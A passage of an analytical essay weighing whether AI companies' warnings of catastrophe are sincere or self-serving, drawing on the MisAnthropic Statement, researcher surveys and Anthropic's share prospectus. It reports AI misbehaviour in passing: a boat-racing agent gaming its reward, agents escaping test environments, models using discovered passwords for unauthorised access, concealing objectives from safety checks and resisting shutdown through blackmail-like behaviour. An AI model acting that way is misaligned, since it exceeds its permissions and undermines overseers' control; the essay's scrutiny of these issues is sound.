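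Moreno assumed that a frightening product should deter investors, yet he also noted in his letter that investors were discussing a valuation near $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. An investor could consistently believe that AI may be catastrophic and that a well-funded Anthropic would make catastrophe less likely, which is roughly how the company justifies its existence. An investor could also buy the shares only because they expected the price to rise.

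OpenAI took a different position that week. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman would accept some hacks, scams and misuse in return for AI's benefits and wide public access, but not a serious loss of control. He called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" for one laboratory to hold the technology and share out the gains. When Politico asked Anthropic to respond, a spokesperson said the company's proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models. Altman's position also suits OpenAI, which sells AI to the public on a huge scale.

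By then, critics had proposed that the companies wanted favourable rules, more sales, cover for their spending, political influence or to help China. A warning can serve several of these aims, but some of them conflict. A company trying to raise its share price would not want investors to think it was short of money. Critics who agree only that there must be some motive give listeners little help in judging the companies' claims.

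### November 2026: the opposite complaint

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its safety brand to attract investors and employees while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Earlier critics had mostly said that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the signatories say that it behaves as if it did not believe its own warnings.

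The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the campaign and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). The same group had collected the signatures of Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in May 2023 for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, sets out its more specific charges:

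- Anthropic pitches recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it.
- In February it dropped the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. People with such different views could sign because the text describes a gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct without saying how likely the catastrophe is. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Verdon, Igor Babuschkin and Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf lead or co-founded companies in the same industry, and Yampolskiy, who also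 signed, has written books on the subject. These interests matter little for the charge about the pause commitments, because anyone can compare the old policy with the new one.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, combined the charges of safetywashing and distraction when Anthropic changed its policy. She said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that its policies had always put future catastrophes ahead of present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors.

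Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, signed the statement and expanded on it in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), posted under his username. He examines the excuse that a company cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. He isn't sure whether this excuse is good enough, but he argues that anyone who relies on it has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances, and that Anthropic has not done so.

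The older complaint persisted. On 1 December, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei wanted the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier developer.

### Five kinds of reply

Most replies from the companies and their defenders fall into five types. The blogger Scott Alexander makes several of these arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

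| Reply | Example | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| We said this before we had a company | Alexander cites a debate that Amodei joined in 2013 | Dated statements with similar content from before the speaker had a stake | A record that begins with the company, or changes with its needs |
| People without a stake agree | Alexander cites academics, and staff who gave up shares | Independent experts who are as worried as company staff | Independent experts who are much less worried, or who depend on company money |
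| It costs us | Amodei says Anthropic gives up sales to Chinese-controlled companies | A loss that an unworried company would have refused to bear | A sacrifice that was unavoidable, or that earned back more than it cost |
| Test us from outside | Altman promises outside testers the same access as staff | Testers who choose their own tests, publish bad results and keep their access | Companies that select the tests, edit the reports or withdraw access |
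| Our rivals are the ones with the motive | Clark says others spend "tremendous amounts of money" to call AI just a tool | Companies that deny the danger and spend heavily to oppose safety rules | Similar spending by the companies that warn, on rules that suit them |

The last reply, like Sacks's attack, is an argument about someone else's financial motives. There is some evidence that commercial interest doesn't always favour warnings, although this wouldn't show that AI is dangerous. Most heads of large technology companies have played the danger down. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Amazon's Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea was "overhyped". Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips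 used to train large models, said that year that AI is only "processing data".

Google's Sundar Pichai was more open when asked about the downsides in 2023, saying that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. But if talk of extinction were an obvious way to sell AI, more of these executives would presumably have tried it. Critics can fairly reply that a reputation for caution helps a company most when its competitors lack one.

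Each of the five replies answers some accusations better than others. The reply that the worry is long-standing addresses people who think the companies invented the danger. It does not answer the MisAnthropic signatories, who can accept that Amodei has worried since 2013 and still ask why he is building the thing he worries about. Outside testing would help with that complaint, but it would not satisfy Karpf, who thinks Anthropic would gain from compulsory testing.

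### What Amodei and Altman said before they had companies

The claim to have worried all along is the easiest to check because the statements are dated. The table shows what the two men said alongside their position at the time.

| Date | Speaker | What he said or did | His position |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Amodei | Debated strategy on the risk from superintelligence with MIRI | No job in the technology industry |
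| February 2015 | Altman | Wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Ten months before OpenAI's launch |
| June 2015 | Altman | Said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", with "great companies" in the meantime | Helping to set up OpenAI |
| July 2017 | Amodei | Described his safety work and hoped that competing developers would cooperate | OpenAI employee |
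| May 2023 | Both | Signed the one-sentence statement on extinction | Heads of rival companies |
| November 2023 | Altman | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | Head of OpenAI, a year after ChatGPT's release |
| September 2024 | Altman | Published an essay on AI's promise whose only specific downside was changes to jobs | Head of OpenAI, weeks before a large funding round |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Published a long essay on AI's benefits | Head of Anthropic |
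| September 2026 | Amodei | Called for a slowdown | Head of Anthropic, two months before its listing |
| September and October 2026 | Altman | Backed the slowdown and said the world should not accept a serious loss of control | Head of OpenAI, which was delaying its listing |

The record clearly supports Amodei's sincerity. Alexander links to a 62-page transcript, dated 27 October 2013, of a discussion between Amodei, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so Amodei could not have been advertising it. But Alexander overstates the case when he says that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. Taking part in the discussion shows that Amodei took the danger seriously, but not how likely he thought it was.

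Amodei's proposals have changed less than his description of the risk. In the 2017 interview he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to make developers cooperate, much as he does in his 2026 essays. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of laboratories to avert such a race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking "How do we win?" If Hedley remembers this correctly, Brockman was thinking hard about money and saw no commercial advantage in the idea. This is useful evidence against the view that Amodei designed it to capture regulators.

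In his speech, Clark also describes a technical example from December 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. It learned to circle through the same high-score barrel, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. According to Clark, Amodei loved the boat because "It explains the safety problem". Their worry therefore came partly from behavior they had seen themselves, in a system they were not selling.

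Altman's record is less helpful to OpenAI. His 2015 warnings came shortly before the company was founded, and he was soon asking people to join and fund a laboratory whose stated purpose was to make AI safe. A critic could say that OpenAI used fear to attract its first staff and funders. In late 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI was far more valuable and still raising money, he mostly reassured people. This is evidence against the simple hype charge, according to which a chief executive should talk up the danger when he most needs investors. But because his tone softened as the company grew, his word is also harder to rely on.

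He may have changed his mind. By 2023 he had seen models that usually did what their users asked, and he could reasonably have found that encouraging. He resumed his warnings after OpenAI's agents had broken out of company test environments, which could reasonably have alarmed him. Public statements alone can't show whether he changed his mind or had a commercial motive. Private messages from 2023 and 2024 in which he expressed the same confidence, or the opposite, could help show which, for example.

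Amodei has also softened his message at times. So8res reports that when Anderson Cooper asked him in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. The closest he came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That is hard to reconcile with the 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" that Moreno quotes, unless Amodei was referring to a much narrower set of outcomes. Someone trying to profit from fear would have had reason to alarm a large television audience ahead of a share sale, but Amodei chose to calm it.

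The early record makes it more likely that Amodei means what he says, but long-held beliefs can be wrong, and the record isn't evidence that current AI systems could escape control. People who feared superintelligence in 2013 were unusually likely to found companies devoted to making it safe, so the heads of those companies are not a random sample of informed opinion. The record also doesn't support Amodei's belief that Anthropic should be among the companies building these systems. He could act on that belief only once he had a company, and it now closely fits his financial interest.

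### Does danger sell?

The accusation that AI companies' warnings are hype and the reply that such warnings are costly both depend on how customers and investors react to the warnings. Fortune published opposing views of that reaction six weeks apart.

Serazio, who thinks a warning can double as advertising, argues that the sales pitch for AI has grown more frenzied as its economics have become more precarious. The technology is extremely expensive, and the investment pays off only if people use AI in all of their thinking, which he says they will do only for something extraordinary. He also notes that an open letter in March 2023 used similar language to ask for a moratorium, before hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment. Such warnings did not stop the investment, but they may not have attracted it either, since the models also became far more useful in those years.

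Gioino argues the reverse, that each time Amodei says Anthropic is the safe company, he reminds buyers that AI is dangerous. Gioino bases this on the history of airlines. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, airlines avoided advertisements that showed mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Airlines later moved safety out of their advertising and into the briefing before take-off, which many have turned into entertainment. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s with a campaign about its security, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, killing 270 people.

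Gioino cites polls in which Americans have become more distrustful of AI, but these do not show that the warnings caused the distrust, since people have also heard about job losses, scams and data centres. Another weakness of the comparison with airlines is that fear of catastrophe gives an individual customer less reason to avoid AI products than fear of a crash gives a passenger to avoid flying. A nervous passenger can avoid a crash by taking the train, but refusing to buy Claude does not protect a company's staff from an AI that escapes from someone else's laboratory.

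Serazio may be right about investors and Gioino about ordinary customers. Corporate buyers worry instead about whether a model will embarrass them, and Amodei has told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures them. A company could get that benefit from a reputation for caution without mentioning extinction. Government is a fourth audience, and its reaction could hurt the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its stance might bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

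Amodei's August post makes his own side's case harder to argue. If his warnings have not made the public dislike AI, as he told Baker, Anthropic has lost less public goodwill because of them than its defenders suggest. He can still say that they have lost the company sales or political support, but he would need to show those losses separately.

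## Whether experts without a stake say the same

If money leads AI companies to issue warnings, AI researchers who don't share in the money should be less worried. If employees play down the danger to protect their shares, outsiders should be more worried. Several surveys of AI researchers, most of whom work at universities, offer a way to check these predictions.

The comparison alone can't settle the matter. Company staff may worry more because they have used models that nobody outside has seen, and people who already feared AI may have chosen to work at companies that share the fear. But if the companies had invented the danger, it would be hard to explain why many people with nothing to gain also believe in it.

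### Three surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running survey is by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that questions people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It ran its latest round in 2024 and released the results in 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up respondents' view of AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". According to Alexander, more than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. He adds that 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, and that most of them were academics with no company affiliation.

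*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, which was larger. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part, a response rate of about 15%. Each respondent received one of three versions of the extinction question at random. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and the version limited to the next hundred years. It was 10% for the third version, which covered extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control future AI.

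Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and cannot be more likely than all kinds together. The gap may be chance, since 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% probability when asked about loss of control and 47% did when asked about AI catastrophe in general. Mentioning control may also have made the danger easier to picture. Either way, the difference between 5% and 10% is not a sound basis for strong conclusions.

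In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Over half of those asked about people's concerns over future AI risks said these came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people with different jobs whether they agreed with the same set of statements. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. About a third thought people can always turn off an AI that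 behaves badly.

University College London (UCL) ran the largest of the three surveys in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers to take part and analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The team calls this a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. One of its members, Karanam, writes "Our survey suggests not" in answer to the title of her own piece, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

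| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited | The chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 authors at leading AI venues | The same | More than half gave at least 10% |
| Field | 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers, 10% of those invited | Whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
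| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, about 4% of those invited | The one thing that most worries them about AI | 3.4% named existential risk |

### Why the surveys seem to disagree

The AI Impacts and UCL results are compatible, because a person's greatest worry may not be the worst thing they think could happen. A researcher might see a 10% chance of extinction this century and be nearly certain that AI will flood the next election with fake videos. That researcher could reasonably name misinformation as their main worry. AI Impacts would count them among the alarmed, but UCL would not.

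There is direct evidence that many researchers think this way. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about half of its respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. Misinformation ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with wrongly set goals ranked seventh. UCL's respondents gave much the same ranking.

UCL's 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these total up to 12%, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. That is about the same as malicious use, the largest single category. Karanam acknowledges that more respondents worried about control or alignment than about extinction. The 4.0% is at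 least as relevant as the 3.4% to a debate about whether people can control AI.

The surveys also differed in their samples and recruitment. AI Impacts wrote only to people who had published at six selective venues, while the UCL team included people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. AI Impacts offered $50 and described its topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress", while UCL offered no payment. UCL's reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 5% finished it, and the team analysed responses from about 4%.

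Most of the researchers invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey did not respond, and their views are unknown. Of those who did respond, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The share among everyone invited would be about 9% if none of the non-respondents agreed, and about 94% if all of them did. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range shows how much any estimate for the whole group depends on assuming that respondents resemble non-respondents.

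A self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered a lightly adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. The audience's median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most.

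AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a good reason to think that nothing so extreme happened in its own survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and such people are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction. Sceptics may still have stayed away for other reasons.

Even careful respondents may not have a precise probability in mind when they answer "5%". AI Impacts mentions an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who means 0.0001% would naturally round to 0% or 1%. This fairly answers the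 claim that researchers really meant "practically zero", but it doesn't make their estimates precise.

### What critics said about the AI Impacts survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he disliked having to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen.

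Dietterich's objection to the assumption of human-level machines applies to only some of the questions. AI Impacts told respondents to make that assumption when they judged AI's overall impact, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The three extinction questions did not include the assumption, and the share was higher, between 41% and 51%. So the assumption doesn't seem to have produced the alarming numbers. Van Erven's point is harder to answer, because respondents who give 5% without any particular mechanism in mind may be reporting a mood. Dietterich also doubted that many of them had analysed the risk carefully.

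Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts did not survey researchers who publish at the main AI ethics conferences, and who might rank the risks differently. She ignored her invitation to the survey, as she does most requests from strangers, and suspected that it attracted junior people and those keen to be heard. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

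The critics also raised the issue of funding. AI Impacts has received support from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction. AI Impacts adds that such funding is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one donor, and that it spent much of the money paying respondents to make the sample less biased.

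Donors can influence which questions a survey team asks, but they can hardly change the answers of thousands of strangers. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL have a perspective too, since they want policymakers to spend less time on speculative risks. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, records that the British government's research agency funded their work, partly through a programme on responsible AI. Each team chose a question likely to bring out what it considers important, and each has criticised the other's methods.

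### Whether people in industry worry more

The accusation that companies exaggerate the danger predicts that people in industry will sound more worried than academics. The surveys give it no support:

- AI Impacts found in 2023 that industry and academic respondents both had median estimates of at least 5%.
- In the UCL survey, about 3% in both groups named existential risk. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%).
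- Field's respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57.

Field's comparison between industry and academia is weak. Every published industry average is a multiple of 1/14 and every safety average is a multiple of 1/7, so it seems that only 14 people from industry and 7 safety researchers answered these questions. With groups that small, the gap of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be due to chance, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

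A bigger problem for all three surveys is that "industry" covers far more than the companies accused of exaggerating. For example, an engineer who builds fraud detection for a bank gains nothing when Anthropic frightens people. The surveys therefore show that working in industry doesn't make researchers more alarmed in general, but not whether holding shares in a frontier developer does.

The surveys also don't fully support Alexander's conclusion that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those at the big companies. The typical respondent in 2023 put the risk at 5% or 10%, while Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. His phrase may cover more outcomes than extinction and disempowerment, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the surveys give more support to the companies' claim that the danger is serious than to Amodei's estimate of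 its size.

One comparison supports the critics. In 2022, Karger's team surveyed 88 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events, and various specialists. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk. The superforecasters had the least to gain from AI or from fear of it, and they were the least worried. But they knew less about AI than the experts, and the question left out disempowerment, so their low estimate could reflect sober judgment, ignorance or the narrower question.

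All of these answers are from 2024 or earlier, so opinion may have shifted since. Tech Brew (2025) notes that UCL's respondents had not yet seen reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower AI progress over the following five years and 39% preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so their results cannot measure the size of any change.

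### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for developing deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Few people understand the technology better, but they disagree sharply about its dangers.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Alexander quotes him as putting the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio, who works outside the companies, began campaigning the same year. LeCun says he isn't worried. He spent years at Facebook, later Meta, and now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun, which makes LeCun's at least a thousand times lower than either of the others.

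Of the three, LeCun is the one with a company, and he is also the one who offers reassurance. This fits better with the idea that money discourages warnings than with some critics' view that it produces them. But three people are far too few to test either theory, and LeCun gives technical reasons for his view that listeners can examine as they would anyone else's.

The other estimates on the list don't match financial interests neatly either. Amodei's estimate is 10–25% and Elon Musk's is 10–30%, about the same as Hinton's and Bengio's. The highest come from Yampolskiy (99.9%), Yudkowsky (over 95%) and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (over 80%), none of whom runs a frontier developer. These three have other stakes, such as their reputations and the support of donors or readers. The estimates on the list also cover different events, because some people mean extinction and others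 include permanent disempowerment.

Some current and former employees of the companies are as worried as Hinton. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

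Coxon, who probably gave up a lot of equity when he left Anthropic, says that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post. If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders believe rather than exaggerate it. But outsiders can't check those private conversations, and Coxon had just resigned in protest, so he may have remembered the most alarming ones best.

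### What the heads of the largest technology companies say

At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Musk was the only one of their leaders who had said outright that AI threatens humanity's existence. Zuckerberg, Bezos, Nadella and Huang had all dismissed the idea at some point.

In June 2023, when an interviewer asked Apple's Tim Cook about the risk of human extinction from AI, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Amazon's Andy Jassy told shareholders in April 2024 that the benefits of generative AI would "astound us all", but did not mention extinction. That month, Zuckerberg was more careful than he had been in 2016, saying that nothing the industry would build in the next year came close to posing such risks.

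In 2014, eight years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zuckerberg apparently thought that talk of AI's dangers could hurt his company. In his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a meeting that year at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg brought LeCun and other researchers along for support. According to Metz, he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by moving into AI.

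Most of these executives had as much reason to reassure people as Amodei may have to warn them, so their silence is weak evidence about AI itself. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were also unusually worried about AI to begin with, so their companies would talk about it differently from Amazon even if they gained nothing by frightening people.

A chief executive doesn't speak for the whole staff. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, the year Nadella said he was not at all worried about human-level AI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including some senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports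 that the signatories included staff of Meta, whose founder had once called such fears hysterical. Signing required little commercial sacrifice, since a slowdown that bound every company would set each one back less than stopping alone.

### How independent the outsiders are

Some university researchers also have financial stakes, because they hold grants from AI companies, own shares, or expect to work in industry later. None of the surveys sorted respondents by their investments, so an academic with a large holding in Google counts as an outsider.

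People who study AI safety have interests of another kind. A researcher who has spent ten years on the danger of losing control of AI would find it painful to conclude that the danger was never real, and would have to find other work. Leaders of groups working on existential risk who attended a summit in 2026 gave a median chance of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, well above the figures for AI researchers in general. Sceptics have similar interests. Someone who has argued for years that discrimination is the real problem with AI would also find it painful to change their mind, and doing so could harm their career.

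It is often unclear whether a job shapes a belief or the belief led to the job. Field found that the least worried people were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of his respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field thinks clearer teaching of such ideas would help. But people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it. Similarly, most philosophers who specialise in religion believe in God and most other philosophers don't, but few people attribute this difference to the others not having read enough.

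This kind of sorting makes it hard to compare a company's staff with outsiders. If worried graduates choose Anthropic because of its reputation, its staff will be more worried than academics even if their shares don't affect their views. If the most worried people refuse to work there, or resign, the remaining staff will look calmer. These effects could cancel out, so even identical answers from both groups wouldn't prove that money makes no difference.

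Agreement is also weaker evidence when people got their views from the same source. In the earlier example, a warning from one neutral expert raised a listener's belief from 0.2 to 0.5. A second expert who reached the same view independently would raise it to 0.8, and a third to about 0.94. If the second and third were only repeating the first, belief should stay at 0.5. Many people who warn about AI have read the same few writers and know one another. Amodei was already discussing superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, and he later worked with Christiano at OpenAI.

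This objection applies less to the AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about the subject, but they were mostly guessing, and some may have taken their estimates from the news. The people best placed to judge whether AI can be controlled have usually spent years among others who worry about it.

A better test would follow the same researchers as they moved between universities and AI companies, and record their estimates before and after they received shares. If their estimates rose when they joined Anthropic and fell when they sold their stock, critics would have evidence that money was behind the warnings. AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions since 2016, so it would only need to ask the same people twice.

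## What the companies tell investors and lawmakers

Surveys cannot easily separate what people believe from the influence of where they work. Another test is to compare what the same company tells different audiences. Anthropic's public essays about the dangers of AI deserve more trust if the company tells investors and legislators much the same thing, even where a warning could hurt its interests, and less if it plays the danger down to them. Outsiders could make this comparison from October 2026, when Anthropic published its share prospectus and Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress.

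### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form includes a prospectus, which describes the business and lists the "risk factors" that could hurt investors. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages.

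ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. The company adds that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" because of goals that don't match human intentions, mistakes in specifying what the system should do, or self-preserving behaviour.

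Other warnings concern Anthropic's control of its own models. Claude writes a large share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. Anthropic warns that if Claude misbehaved in that work, the result could be "models operating outside of our intended controls" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also says that its models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so their alignment may become harder to measure. The company admits that it might notice a large acceleration in AI development only after it had happened (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*).

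Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. She counts 69,800 words in that section, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

### Why a warning in a prospectus is cheap

Much of this length is due to American securities law, which requires a company selling shares to describe the material factors that make them a risky investment. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For a possible event, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be, so even an improbable disaster can be material if it would destroy the company.

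Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact it needed to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover at most the offering price of the shares, which totals more than $80 billion for Anthropic's whole offering. An unnecessary warning, by contrast, adds only a few lines to the filing.

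Warnings also protect the company if its optimistic claims prove wrong. Anthropic tells investors that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach. If that doesn't happen and the shares collapse, the company's lawyers can point to the pages of risks. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) argues that the warning is there because the law requires it. Investors bought $81 billion of shares despite the warnings.

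Such a warning is weak evidence that the danger is real, as the arithmetic from the earlier example shows. Suppose a company with careful lawyers would include the warning with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.9 if it weren't. A listener who initially gave the danger a 0.2 probability of being real should then raise that to only about 0.21.

Some sentences in the risk factors are stronger evidence than this. Courts have allowed investors to sue companies that presented a problem as a possibility after it had already occurred. In 2023, for example, a federal appeals court let shareholders proceed with such a claim against Facebook over the misuse of its users' data. Companies therefore have a strong reason to report what has already gone wrong, but no comparable reason to invent failures. Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented",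 and its admission that this has happened is better evidence than its warning that it may happen again.

Mills lists similar admissions. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic also says that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down. These statements describe actual events and would embarrass a company that wanted to claim its present models are fully under control. Anthropic adds that it found no evidence of the four models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight, but this reassurance rests on the company's own investigation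 and carries only the weight of ordinary testimony.

The law encourages companies to warn of risks, so it is informative when a company's warning is milder than it could have been. The State of AI, a website, noted before the filing that Anthropic would take a legal risk by underplaying the risk of extinction, because its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, had publicly said that AI could kill everyone. A plaintiff could quote him against the prospectus. If Anthropic softened its language anyway, it most likely did so because it expected stronger language to put investors off.

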